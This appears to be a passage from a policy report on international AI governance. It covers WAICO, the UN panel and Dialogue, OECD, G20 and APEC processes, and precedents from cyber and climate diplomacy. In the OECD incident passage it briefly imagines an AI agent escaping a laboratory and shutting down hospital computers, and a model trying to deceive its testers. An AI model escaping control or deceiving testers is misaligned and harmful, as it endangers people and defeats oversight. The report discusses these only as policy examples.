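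The new organisation is in tension with China's support for the UN. In 2023 Beijing backed an institution within the UN framework, whereas WAICO operates outside it, as Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) points out. According to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026* (2026), a reporter asked the day after the signing how WAICO would relate to the UN's own AI work. Lin answered that China was committed to AI governance under the UN, but did not explain how the two would divide the work. The agreement lists promoting "convergence" with the UN process as one of WAICO's functions. Magliveras suspects that WAICO's rules could become a cornerstone of any future UN legal text on AI, so a government that stays out of WAICO may still face its rules at the UN.

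China's offers so far are modest. In a speech at the Shanghai conference, *Full text*, Xi (2026) promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars over five years, or about 1,000 a year. He also promised to help 30 countries use a Chinese weather-warning system that relies on AI. Some of the Brookings experts thought China had done more for poorer countries by releasing open models than through its diplomacy.

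A country can join WAICO without taking China's side. In June 2026 Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure supplies of chips and critical minerals. Three weeks later its deputy prime minister signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai. Since Washington's order on Claude Fable 5 in June, many Pax Silica members have wanted reassurance that they will keep their access to American frontier models, so a government could understandably want a second supplier.

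### How the UN's AI bodies work

The American-led General Assembly resolution of 2024 dealt with AI and sustainable development, and the Chinese-led one of the same year dealt with capacity-building. Such resolutions are not binding, but they can lend authority to what a government already wants to do. When a third AI training workshop for other countries opened in Beijing in October 2025, a foreign ministry spokesperson described it as a way of implementing the UN resolution, according to China Daily (2025).

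The two standing bodies took longer to set up. In September 2024 an advisory group that Guterres had appointed recommended a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue. Governments promised both that month in the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital cooperation. Spain and Costa Rica then led months of negotiations over the details, and the General Assembly adopted the result by consensus on 26 August 2025.

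The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, co-chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, has 40 members from all the UN's regions. The panel assesses evidence, much as UN scientific bodies do for climate change and atomic radiation, and leaves policy to governments. In its first report, published in July 2026, the panel warned that by the time the evidence on a danger is clear, it may be too late to act. It also found that the size of the software tasks AI agents were taking on was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling the agents lagged behind. Bengio and Ressa made no policy recommendations because they thought doing so would politicise the panel's work.

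The United States and China can pay for their own research on these questions. The panel is most useful to the many governments that have no AI testers and would otherwise depend on what American or Chinese companies tell them.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of governments, companies, researchers and civil society. Delegations from 163 countries attended the first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Military AI was not on the agenda, since governments prefer to discuss it in security forums such as the UN talks on autonomous weapons.

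The session ended with a summary by its two co-chairs, which committed no government to anything. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas where they saw views beginning to converge:

- AI holds great promise for development, provided that governments weigh its risks and build countries' capacity as well as their access.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills decide which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
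- Developers and governments must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout an AI system's life.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring them together.

Probably no government would object to much of this list. It does not cover what a developer should test before releasing a model, or when a government should report an accident. A second session is due in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, with co-chairs from South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis. The General Assembly has not yet authorised a third.

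### Why the United States objects

The Trump administration opposed the whole approach. Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said at a Security Council debate on 24 September 2025 that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. CSIS found no other country that took this position. American officials stayed away from the Dialogue's formal launch the next day, though Microsoft and Meta took part.

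The American administration thinks international rules would slow innovation, and Kratsios called concern about existential risk an "ideological fixation". In its AI Action Plan, the administration complained that many international efforts promote "burdensome regulations" and "cultural agendas that do not align with American values", and that Chinese influence over them is growing. American diplomats also raised sovereignty at the General Assembly's disarmament committee that autumn, and called efforts to control AI through the UN "counterproductive". Washington would rather work with like-minded countries, and hopes American technology will become the world's standard through wide use.

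This was a sharp break with earlier policy. In 2019, during Trump's first term, the United States endorsed the OECD's AI principles. Under Biden, it signed the declaration at the first AI summit and led a UN resolution on AI. Even in August 2025, the resolution that set up the panel and the Dialogue passed by consensus, meaning no government insisted on a vote.

Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, answered that regulation would stay with sovereign governments and that the UN would only provide "platforms for international cooperation", according to NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*. Gill was right about the powers of the two bodies. Magliveras, who wants the UN to do more, agrees that its current AI initiatives cannot produce binding rules and notes that nobody there is discussing a treaty.

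The American objection makes more sense as a worry about the future. Guterres wants a global governance system, Tammsaar compared the Dialogue with the founding of the UN, and China has supported an institution to govern AI since 2023. A government that opposes global governance of AI has some reason to object before the new bodies gain influence, but it could also do so while taking part in them.

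American officials have since moved partly in that direction. They sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in Kratsios's office, to the Geneva session in July 2026, where Strickland spoke about adoption and economic growth. This was working-level representation at a meeting that more than 60 ministers attended.

### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

The AI summits are a useful test of what Washington will accept, since no government has to sign. After Bletchley Park, governments met in Seoul, Paris and, in February 2026, New Delhi.

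According to CSIS, American officials had not yet rejected global governance outright when the United States declined to sign the Paris declaration in February 2025. Kratsios later recalled that Vice President JD Vance had tried at the Paris summit to turn the conversation "from safety to opportunity". The declaration was non-binding, so its legal force cannot have been the main reason the United States declined to sign.

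Kratsios was blunter a year later in New Delhi. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he declared, "We totally reject global governance of AI", and complained that the UN Dialogue maintained "a general atmosphere of fear". Yet the United States and China both endorsed the New Delhi declaration. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported 86 countries and two international organisations among the first signatories. The declaration called for secure and trustworthy AI and listed some voluntary projects, but contained no concrete commitments.

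The summit's subject probably helped, because the Indian hosts had chosen to focus on spreading the benefits of AI, which suited an administration that wanted to sell American systems abroad. Kratsios announced new financing to help developing countries buy these systems, and a branch of the Peace Corps, the American volunteer programme, to help put them to use. These offers compete directly with China's training places and open models. They also address developing countries' demand for access without giving the UN any role.

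An American official looking for wide support could therefore propose voluntary work on access and skills and expect both Washington and Beijing to sign. New Delhi gives much less reason to expect that all countries would promise to report AI accidents.

### What 1,041 policy documents show

Turobov, a researcher at Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, thinks governments already agree on far more than the rivalry between the United States and China suggests. The Cambridge team analysed 1,041 AI policy documents from a decade of work by the UN, the OECD, the World Trade Organization, NATO, APEC, the G20, the African Union and ASEAN. The team found that these bodies were setting similar priorities, though it had expected them to be splitting into rival camps.

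In *Pragmatic pluralism*, Turobov, Coyle and Harding (2025) used a large language model to sort 327 of the documents by theme. These came from APEC, ASEAN, the African Union and the G20 between 2015 and 2024. The researchers checked the quotations by hand, developed the final themes themselves and then mapped the connections between them. All four bodies gave priority to the same ten themes, including the digital economy, education and skills, gender equality, and climate policy.

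The team's main idea is "functional equivalence", meaning that different rules can serve the same purpose. APEC's members, for example, tend to pursue transparency by having officials approve the use of AI in advance, while ASEAN wants people to know when an AI system affects a decision about them. Turobov argues that both approaches let people examine and challenge such decisions. If so, governments can cooperate without adopting identical laws or waiting for the great powers to reach a comprehensive agreement.

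The study is good evidence that officials around the world worry about similar things, but much weaker evidence that their governments would accept the same duties. The documents include press releases and many non-binding statements, in which a government can support a goal without paying for it or changing a law. Some of the shared themes, such as "digital transformation" and "policy development", are so broad that any of these bodies would probably mention them.

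The African Union wants control over African data to prevent what it calls digital colonialism, while APEC wants data to cross borders freely to help trade. Turobov and colleagues treat both positions as reasonable responses to different economic conditions, and they may well be right. But a treaty could not easily require countries to keep data within their borders while also letting it move freely across them.

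The eight bodies are also less independent of each other than Turobov implies. The United States, China and Indonesia each belong to several of them, and the G20 took its AI principles largely from the OECD. Some of the similarity must come from the same governments repeating themselves, or from one body borrowing another's text.

The 327 documents also end in 2024, before American policy changed. Kratsios has since called climate and equity "obsessions" that serve as excuses for bureaucracy, so the United States now objects to themes it accepted in APEC and the G20 a few years ago. The ten themes do not include testing dangerous models or reporting accidents.

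These problems weaken the claim of convergence more than they weaken Turobov's practical advice, which is to start with a shared problem, such as adapting to climate change or using AI in schools, and build cooperation around it. That seems a sensible way to choose projects for the UN, as long as nobody expects agreement on schools to lead to agreement on frontier models.

### Would American absence help China?

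Critics' first complaint about the UN route is that it is slow. Twenty-two months passed between the recommendation for a dialogue and its first session. If the size of the tasks that AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months, as the UN panel estimates, it doubled at least three times in that period. The UN's defenders can answer that setting up a body takes longer than running one, and that the panel plans to publish short briefs between its annual reports. They could also point out that Washington and Beijing took 28 months to get from their first round of official AI talks to their second.

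The weak texts are harder to defend. CSIS calls the resolution behind the Dialogue a "minimum common denominator", and the co-chairs' summary is no stronger. Some of the experts at Brookings were more positive, because the panel had got the UN talking about safety as well as development, and because developing countries had their first real chance to influence the debate. One suggested that the UN should coordinate existing bodies instead of creating new rules, which is a much smaller but more realistic role than the one Guterres has in mind.

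The same experts doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much of substance unless the United States and China first cooperated on specific issues, such as how to respond to incidents involving open-weight models. If they are right, the UN could offer other countries an arrangement that the two powers had already made, but it could not easily produce one while the two disagreed.

Washington's main objection to these forums is China's influence over the agenda. CSIS believes China's leaders see AI governance at the UN as a chance to weaken American leadership and win friends. Chinese diplomats also use the UN to attack export controls, as Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu did in September 2025 when he complained at the Security Council about "artificially imposed technological barriers". Decisions by consensus would also dilute American influence over technical standards.

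The usual reply is that the United States makes the problem worse by staying away. CSIS warns that American disengagement leaves a vacuum that China appears ready to fill. Chinese diplomats can present their country as the great power that listens to poorer countries, and no American of equal rank is there to point out that China also restricts what its companies and citizens may do with AI.

The first Dialogue does not fully support either side. Two of the four areas in the co-chairs' summary, on gaps in capacity and on the role of the UN, are in line with Chinese policy. But the passage on human rights and children is closer to European priorities, and none of the four areas covers export controls or exclusive groups. China did not get everything it wanted even though the Americans were present only at working level, partly because other governments were there too. The EU's representative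 argued for an independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. South Korea, an American ally, will co-chair the next session.

A co-chairs' summary is an easy test, though, because nobody has to negotiate it line by line. The future of the Dialogue will be a harder test. The General Assembly will have to renew its mandate for it to continue after May 2027, and governments could use the renewal to give it more to do. The United States will have only one of 193 votes, so American diplomats could influence the wording far more by joining the drafting than by voting against the result.

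## The case for agreeing in a smaller group first

The United States has far more say over a text in the OECD, which has about 40 members, or the G7, which has seven, than in a larger body. China belongs to neither the OECD nor the G7. Supporters of starting small therefore want governments with similar laws to agree on definitions, tests and standards for AI before asking China to accept them.

Governments cannot keep the promise to warn other countries of a serious AI accident until they decide how serious an accident must be and whether a near miss counts. American, Japanese and Canadian officials can work through these questions using real cases from their own companies, with less fear that someone at the table will exploit what they hear. China would also find it harder to dismiss a text that several countries already use than a proposal from the United States alone. If those countries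 write the text into law, Chinese companies will have to follow it to sell there, whatever their own government has signed.

American officials can write rules without China in the OECD, the G7 and a network of government testing bodies. In the G20 and APEC they need China's consent, but they have only 20 other members to satisfy in each. In 2019 governments used both kinds of group in turn, with some success.

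### How the OECD's principles reached China

On 22 May 2019 the OECD's members and six other countries, including Brazil and Argentina, adopted a recommendation on AI. Under its five principles, the people who build and use AI should aim for AI that benefits people and the planet, respect human rights and democratic values, be open about how their systems work, keep them safe, and answer for the results. Its five recommendations to governments cover matters such as research funding and worker training.

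Japan, an OECD member, held the G20 presidency that year. On 8 and 9 June its ministers hosted their G20 counterparts in Tsukuba, where they agreed on a set of G20 AI Principles. They copied the OECD's five principles almost word for word, but treated other parts of the text differently:

| Part of the OECD text | What the G20 did with it |
|---|---|
| Five principles for people who build and use AI | Supported them, in nearly the same words |
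| Five recommendations to governments | "Took note" of them, which in diplomacy means acknowledging a text without endorsing it |
| Definitions of terms such as "AI system" | Left them out |
| An instruction to an OECD committee to monitor progress | Left it out |

At the Osaka summit on 28 and 29 June, the G20 leaders, including Xi, welcomed the principles. Turobov (2025), in *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race*, notes that the leaders called the principles "non-binding" and acknowledged that they came from the OECD. Xi had endorsed a text by a group without China in less than six weeks.

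Relations between Washington and Beijing were poor at the time. The Trump administration had put Huawei on a trade blacklist a week before the OECD adopted its text. The 2019 effort succeeded without goodwill between the two governments, so officials today need not wait for friendlier relations before trying something similar.

But China gave up very little. It even accepted the reference to "democratic values", which nobody can have expected to change how it governs. Chinese experts were also publishing principles that spring, with much the same language about fairness, privacy and safety, so the OECD's text contained little that they had not already endorsed. The G20 dropped the definitions and the monitoring, which would have made the principles easier to apply and check. The case shows that Beijing will accept general wording from a group it does not belong to, but it is poor evidence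 that Beijing would let foreigners examine a Chinese laboratory or promise to report an accident within a day.

Turobov read 71 official G20 documents from 2016 to 2024 and found no language of competition, race or rivalry in the passages on AI governance. Each presidency also added to the G20's work on AI. Italy's applied accountability and privacy to AI at work in 2021, and Brazil's raised algorithmic bias in hiring in 2024. Turobov concludes that the members deliberately kept their other disputes out of their discussions of AI.

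Diplomats who need every member's consent would leave out words like "rivalry" anyway, so the absence of such words proves little about how governments behave. Turobov also accepts that technical cooperation may be limited, and that the documents barely address who owns AI systems and who profits from them. The accumulated wording still has some practical value, because a Chinese diplomat who now objected to transparency in AI would be objecting to something Xi endorsed in Osaka.

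### What members can do without China

The OECD has staff who can spend years on a definition. Its members revised their definition of an AI system in 2023, and European lawmakers adopted a very similar one in the EU's AI Act. Wording from a non-binding recommendation became part of binding law in 27 countries. This is better evidence than the G20 principles that a small group's text can become more influential, although most of those countries were already OECD members.

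The OECD has also worked on defining what counts as an AI incident, which Washington and Beijing have left open in their incident channel. Its experts distinguish an AI incident, in which a system has led to actual harm, from an AI hazard, in which it plausibly could. It would be an incident if an agent escaped from a laboratory and shut down a hospital's computers, and a hazard if a laboratory found that its model had tried to deceive its testers but nobody had yet been harmed. A channel that covered only incidents would leave out the attempted deception, which foreign governments might most want to hear about.

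OECD staff also compile a database of AI incidents from news reports. It can show which kinds of accident are becoming more common, but it misses any that journalists never discover. It probably undercounts accidents in China, where the press has less freedom to report them. In 2025 the OECD published a common format for reporting incidents, so that governments could at least record the same facts about each one.

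In October 2023, the G7 leaders agreed through the Hiroshima process on a voluntary code of conduct for companies developing advanced AI. It covers matters such as testing models before release and sharing information about dangers. For reporting under the code, the OECD asks developers a standard set of questions about how they find and manage risks, and publishes their answers. About 20 organisations took part in the first round in 2025, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, but not DeepSeek or Alibaba. Readers can compare the practices that companies report but cannot confirm them, because the OECD does not audit the answers.

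A company can file a report even if its government belongs to neither the G7 nor the OECD. Chinese developers who want foreign customers might have a reason to volunteer. Beijing would not have to sign anything, but it would have to tolerate these companies answering questions written by a group of foreign governments.

Testing may be the best subject for a group of allies. In November 2024, nine countries and the European Union launched a network of AI safety institutes, government bodies that study and test advanced models. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. CAISI represents the United States in the network, and China is not a member.

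In the network's first joint exercise, American, British and Singaporean testers examined the same Meta model and found that small differences in method could change the results. If American testers reported that a model failed a biology test and Chinese testers reported that it passed, neither government would know, without a common method, whether they disagreed about the model or had set up the test differently. Allies can find and fix such problems more easily than rivals because they can show each other the test questions. American officials could then bring a tested method to the Super Intelligence Dialogue without revealing the dangerous questions.

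Without China, though, these bodies cannot deal with much of the problem. Their members cannot examine what Chinese laboratories keep private, and their codes place no duty on the developers of the best models that anyone can download. China could adhere to the OECD recommendation without joining the OECD, as Brazil and Argentina did in 2019, but it chose to endorse only the weaker G20 version. Chinese diplomats can also cite these bodies when they complain to developing countries about "exclusive groups".

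The group is also less like-minded than advocates of this approach assume. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration listed the OECD and the G7 alongside the UN among the bodies whose work on AI worried it, and complained of vague codes of conduct. The EU has a binding AI law of a kind the administration opposes. Washington and Brussels can probably still agree on how to measure a model's abilities, but they would find it much harder to agree on what a developer must do about the results.

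### The G20 under an American presidency

The United States holds the G20 presidency in 2026 and has used it mainly to prevent new institutions. Before a meeting of technology and trade ministers in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 and 2 September, a White House official said Washington would press members not to establish new bodies to govern AI (Stan 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*). Canada had signalled that it would argue for balancing innovation with public trust and safety.

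Kratsios, who hosted the meeting with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, planned to tell the ministers that governments "should not treat every emerging technology as a first-of-a-kind policy problem". The administration also had a commercial motive. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, said in The News International's *US pushes 'hands-off' AI regulation at G20 amid China rivalry* (2026) that the rise of Chinese open-weight models had made the administration more anxious to keep other countries using American technology.

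Ministers at the G20 Innovation Ministerial reached consensus on a six-part statement. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026) lists the parts as innovation policy, economic opportunity, technical training, intellectual property, standards, and industrial investment. The ministers also agreed on the Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies. IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026) explains that, under these principles, governments should rely on each sector's existing rules where they can and write new ones only for new problems. Kratsios gave the example of drone deliveries, which aviation rules were not written to cover.

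According to RYT9's *G20 เห็นพ้องหลักการส่งเสริมนวัตกรรม AI เตือนกฎเข้มงวดเกินไปอาจฉุดเทคโนโลยี*, the ministers also warned against excessively strict rules for technologies such as AI. The EU and China both accepted this warning, which is close to the American position. Canada's concerns are harder to find in the principles, though the call for "trusted" adoption of technology may be as much as Canada could get.

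A consensus rule suits a government that wants nothing new. Canada or the EU would have needed every member's agreement to create an AI body, so the United States could block one by itself. The G20 ministers announced an AI Prosperity Compact on technical training and partnerships with companies. But the White House mentioned no money, deadlines or enforcement for it, according to *G20 ministers agree on six-part framework for emerging technology* (2026).

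Stan points out that in the same week, the chair of the Financial Stability Board told G20 finance ministers that cyberattacks using AI were the most immediate threat to financial stability. G20 leaders set up that board in 2009, after the financial crisis, and China is a member. So the G20 has created a lasting technical body that includes China before, when its members were frightened enough.

Lutnick said "all 20 countries" had agreed in Chapel Hill. The published list of participants includes Poland and every G20 member except South Africa. Trump had announced in November 2025 that he would not invite South Africa to Miami. A host can reach agreement more easily by leaving out a member, but other governments may then wonder whether the G20 will invite them next time.

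Jiang Chenghua, a vice commerce minister, represented China. Yicai reported that Jiang defended open-source AI and wanted the UN to be the main channel for setting standards, which is far from what Washington wants. China joined the consensus anyway. As in 2019, Beijing could accept a text that others had largely shaped because it required no change in Chinese policy.

The text for the leaders' summit in Miami is less settled. In early November a Russian deputy foreign minister, Alexander Pankin, described a draft focused on economic problems, according to Карпенко's *МИД России сообщил о подготовке итогового документа саммита G20 в США* (2026). On 4 December Russia's G20 ambassador, Marat Berdyev, said the draft was advanced but that members still disagreed, particularly about trade. *При обсуждении декларации G20 есть разногласия, отметили в МИД* (РИА Новости, 2026) reports that the newspaper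 Izvestia attributed the dispute to American efforts to legitimise certain trade restrictions.

Neither Russian official mentioned AI. The leaders could endorse what their ministers agreed in September without further negotiation. The larger risk for AI is probably that a quarrel over tariffs prevents any joint declaration.

### What APEC leaders agreed in Shenzhen

China held the APEC presidency in 2026 and had its own plans for AI. EconoTimes' *China's APEC AI Proposal Puts Safety and Digital Access on Summit Agenda* (2026) describes a Chinese draft that encouraged using AI in health care, education and energy, and called for safe and trusted development. On 17 November Chen Xu, the Chinese chair of APEC's senior officials, announced "an important consensus" on AI issues. Officials had discussed safe deployment and, for the first time, the role of data in AI's growth, according to AsiaOne's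 *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says* (2026).

The leaders' texts two days later were more cautious. In their main declaration, the Shenzhen Outlook (APEC, 2026), they promised to encourage responsible innovation that puts people first and to spread "digital and emerging technologies" to every part of the economy. They also encouraged governments to address risks such as online scams and the deliberate misuse of technology. They did not mention testing models or reporting accidents in those passages.

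A separate leaders' statement on jobs and skills (APEC, 2026) mentions AI only in the title of the APEC AI Initiative, a programme for 2026 to 2030 that leaders had adopted the year before in South Korea. If this statement grew out of the Chinese draft, as seems likely, the language on safe and trusted AI disappeared during the negotiations. Delegates may also have avoided the argument over whether to write "AI" or "super intelligence" by using the phrase "digital and emerging technologies".

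Still, the leaders assigned an APEC working group on jobs and training to carry out the statement, and officials will report on progress every year. This commitment is modest, but it goes further than the American summary of the Chapel Hill meeting. It also suits APEC, whose members have long worked together on practical matters such as customs and business travel.

In Shenzhen, the Chinese hosts could put safety on the agenda, but they could not keep it in the final text without the consent of 20 other economies, including the United States. Canada had the same difficulty in Chapel Hill. This may somewhat reassure Americans who fear that China will write the world's AI rules in such forums, but the consensus rule would weaken an American safety proposal just as easily.

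### Summits as settings for two-party talks

Trump and Xi reached their understanding on military AI on the sidelines of the APEC meeting. Biden and Xi had affirmed human control over nuclear weapons in November 2024, when both were in Lima for APEC. Trump and Xi also met separately on the last day of the 2019 Osaka summit and agreed to resume trade talks. These two-party meetings dealt with more specific questions than the vague multilateral texts from the same occasions.

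Summits make it easier for rival leaders to meet. A leader who travels abroad just to see a rival may look like a supplicant, but at a summit both leaders have another reason to be there. The date is also fixed long in advance, which gives officials a deadline. Meetings of several delegations help lower-ranking officials in the same way. Yicai reported that Jiang held separate meetings in Chapel Hill with the heads of several delegations, including the American one.

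The G20 summit in Miami may be the clearest case yet for agreeing in a smaller group first. In July, *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) cited two unnamed delegation members who said the United States was hollowing out the summit's agenda. They said American negotiators wanted to remove language on poverty reduction, energy transition and gender, and to concentrate on subjects such as immigration, terrorism and "fair trade". The subjects they listed did not include AI. One of them said the Americans treated the summit as "a pretty backdrop for a photo of Trump and Xi".

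Two people on the losing side of a negotiation made these complaints, and the White House and the State Department did not immediately respond to them. But the problem is real, because developing countries that want the G20 to discuss poverty will resent serving as an audience for Washington and Beijing, and an American official may later need their support for an AI text at the UN.

Miami is well timed for the AI talks. It falls less than four weeks after Shenzhen, soon enough for the two leaders to put the military understanding into agreed words or to say what counts as an incident, though their officials would need to prepare the wording beforehand. Officials cannot count on such chances every year. Neither Trump nor Xi attended the G20 summit in Johannesburg in November 2025.

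### Will Beijing accept rules it did not write?

The usual objection to starting without China is that Beijing will refuse to sign a finished text, as some states have done with Council of Europe conventions they had no part in drafting. Chinese diplomats can also now take their own rules to WAICO, an option they lacked in 2019.

Supporters can reply that China has already accepted texts shaped by other countries, which critics say it will not do. In 2019 it accepted principles that the OECD had written, and in 2026 it accepted a statement in Chapel Hill that reflected American priorities. That reply is fair, but in both cases China received the text in the G20, where it could ask for changes and refuse its consent. Beijing seems willing to accept other countries' wording if it has a chance to edit it. It would be much harder to get China to agree to a treaty text that it could only sign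 or reject.

The reply also works only for promises that require little sacrifice. A duty to report hidden accidents would embarrass Chinese companies and perhaps expose state secrets, and the backing of 40 governments would not change that. China would want something in return, such as an equal duty on American laboratories. The OECD cannot offer that on Washington's behalf, so American negotiators would have to offer it themselves, after first persuading their own government and companies to accept it.

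Waiting for allies also delays work with China. The 2019 text moved quickly because it was so general, whereas the OECD's work on incidents took years. If Washington had insisted on finishing that work before approaching Beijing, the two governments would have no incident channel today. Their channel still lacks a definition of an incident, and the OECD's definition does not apply to China. American officials could propose the OECD's wording in the next round of talks, perhaps without emphasizing its source, and let their Chinese counterparts edit it.

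## Whether two-party agreements last and spread to other countries

Past agreements offer some evidence that other countries will follow the US-China incident channel. Between 2013 and 2015, Washington and Beijing reached understandings on refrigerant gases, carbon emissions and cyber theft, and within four years a much larger group of governments had agreed to something similar on all three. But Beijing has repeatedly cut off talks over unrelated disputes, and by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking its promise on cyber theft.

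A government can copy an agreement's text without changing its behaviour, and it may have been moving towards the same policy before the two powers agreed on anything. Judging these cases fairly requires checking whether other governments adopted the wording, whether any government kept the commitment, and how much the first agreement contributed to either.

### The 2015 promise on cyber theft

The United States had long argued that governments may spy for national security but should not steal companies' secrets to help their own firms. The Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China Cyber Deal Takes Norm Against Economic Espionage Global* reports that this distinction won little support, even from allies. In 2013 Edward Snowden weakened the American case further by revealing that US agencies had gathered information on foreign companies to prepare for trade and diplomatic negotiations.

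China gave way under pressure. In May 2014 the Justice Department indicted five Chinese military officers for hacking American companies, and in the summer of 2015 news reports suggested that the administration was ready to impose sanctions. Segal and Laskai write in *A New Old Threat* that sanctions would have overshadowed Xi's first summit in Washington, so Beijing sent a senior Communist Party official, Meng Jianzhu, to negotiate.

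On 25 September 2015, Obama and Xi promised that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give its companies a commercial advantage. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2015) also announced a twice-yearly ministerial dialogue on cybercrime and a hotline for problems with requests for help.

The wording spread quickly. China made a similar promise to Britain the next month. On 16 November, 52 days after the Washington announcement, G20 leaders meeting in Antalya, Turkey, affirmed that no country should conduct or support such theft. Their passage, as reproduced on the national security law website Lawfare, follows the September text almost word for word. Obama told reporters that the United States had drafted it, according to the Washington Examiner's *G20 leaders get tough on cyber espionage*. China later made similar promises to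 Australia and Canada.

The first agreement very probably caused the second. American diplomats had failed for years to persuade other countries to accept this rule, but Russia, Brazil and the rest of the G20 accepted it within two months after China did.

It is less clear how much Chinese behaviour changed. Segal's *The U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later* cites FireEye, an American security company, which found that break-ins by the Chinese hacking groups it tracked fell from 60 in February 2013 to fewer than 10 by May 2016. The promise cannot explain the whole decline, which began long before it. Xi was bringing the army's hackers under central control at the time and cracking down on officials who used state resources for crime. Still, FedScoop reported that the drop accelerated around the time of the announcement.

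Some of the hackers may have turned to other countries. The security firm Kaspersky found that Chinese hacking of Russia's defence, nuclear and aviation industries rose nearly threefold in the first seven months of 2016. Others probably became harder to detect.

The improvement lasted about two years. In November 2017 American prosecutors charged three employees of a Chinese security firm with hacking Siemens and other companies for commercial gain. A year later Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said the Chinese were "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement. C4ISRNET's *What happens when the US-China cyber agreement isn't working* (2018) quotes Joyce as saying China's behaviour had eroded over the past year. But he also told reporters that the number of attacks had dropped "dramatically" since 2015, according to the South China Morning Post.

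Segal and Laskai see two possible reasons for China's return to hacking. Beijing may always have meant to continue, using more skilled hackers from its Ministry of State Security who were less likely to get caught. Or Chinese leaders may have decided they had little to gain from the promise once the Trump administration imposed tariffs and restricted Chinese investment. The second explanation is more worrying for AI because it means a trade dispute could undo a promise that had been working.

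The agreement also left a gap, because China could justify hacking a defence contractor, or a firm whose products have military uses, as ordinary spying for national security. The Strategist's *Careful what you wish for* finds fairly limited evidence of intrusions since 2015 that plainly break the agreement's terms. American agencies seemed unsure whether China was complying. In the spring of 2018 the US Trade Representative's office claimed that China had violated the agreement, but in July the State Department was still "monitoring" China's adherence, according to Mitchell (2018), *State Dept. 'monitoring China's adherence' to '15 agreement on espionage*.

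These arrangements outlasted the Obama administration by only a few months. Officials held three rounds of the cybercrime dialogue in 2015 and 2016, and the Chinese side reported that the hotline was working by August 2016. The Trump administration replaced the dialogue with a broader one on law enforcement, which met once, in October 2017.

The G20 did no better at enforcing the rule, even though more governments had made the promise. Economic cyber espionage dipped after 2015 and then tripled between 2017 and 2022, according to The Strategist's *State-sponsored economic cyber espionage for commercial purposes on the rise*. These figures cover many states besides China, and better detection may account for part of the increase. But The Strategist's *Economic cyber-espionage* (2025) reports that Indonesia, India and Brazil all left the subject off the agenda when they held the G20 presidency.

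### From the Beijing announcement to the Paris Agreement

The 2014 climate announcement had a deeper effect on a wider agreement. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set emissions targets only for developed countries. China wanted to keep that division, and the United States refused to join any treaty that preserved it.

At the Copenhagen climate conference in 2009, the big emitters agreed on an accord among themselves but could not get all the other countries to accept it. Todd Stern, the American climate envoy from 2009 to 2016, recounts in the U.S.-China Dialogue Podcast's *Todd Stern* (2019) that Obama walked unannounced into a meeting of the leaders of China, India, Brazil and South Africa, and within an hour had their agreement to some international review of developing countries' reports on emissions. When the text reached the full conference, enough governments objected that the conference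 could only "take note" of the accord.

In early 2014, Stern's team suggested that the two presidents announce their targets for the Paris conference together, more than a year ahead. Stern liked the idea but doubted that China, given its ties with other developing countries, would want to appear so close to Washington. The negotiations took about nine months and never leaked. Each side had to be comfortable with the other's target, since neither president wanted to announce his own alongside a weak one.

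Obama and Xi made the announcement in Beijing that November. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2014), the United States would cut its emissions to 26-28% below their 2005 level by 2025. China would aim to have its carbon dioxide emissions peak around 2030 and to get about a fifth of its energy from non-fossil sources by then.

The United States and China also agreed that the Paris deal would reflect countries' "common but differentiated responsibilities", as developing countries had always insisted, but "in light of different national circumstances". The added words suited the Americans because they implied that a country's duties would grow as it became richer. The Center for Climate and Energy Solutions' *Differentiation in a 2015 Climate Agreement* (2015) notes that governments used the same qualification at the UN climate talks in Lima the following month. The Paris Agreement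 included it a year later.

That is strong evidence that the two powers shaped the wording, but the case that they caused the agreement is weaker. Governments had decided in 2011 to negotiate a deal covering every country, and in 2013 to let each country choose its own contribution. Washington and Beijing did not invent either idea, but they settled the dispute most likely to derail the negotiations, though Stern recalls still being in difficult negotiations with the Chinese two days before the Paris conference ended.

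*The Paris Agreement on Climate Change* offers an explanation based on the political science concept of a "k-group", the smallest set of countries that can gain from solving a shared problem even if everyone else does nothing. China and the United States accounted for so much of the climate problem that no k-group could work without them. Their importance in frontier AI is similar, which makes this precedent encouraging. But the other governments in Paris had already spent more than 20 years negotiating under a UN climate convention, and a US-China text on AI incidents would have no comparable treaty to build on.

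### How rivals wrote the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union drafted a binding treaty for the whole world to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, starting from rival texts they put forward in 1965. Their main dispute was over plans to give West Germany a share in a NATO nuclear force. They resolved it in private by agreeing to ban the transfer of nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and not to mention the American weapons already based in Europe.

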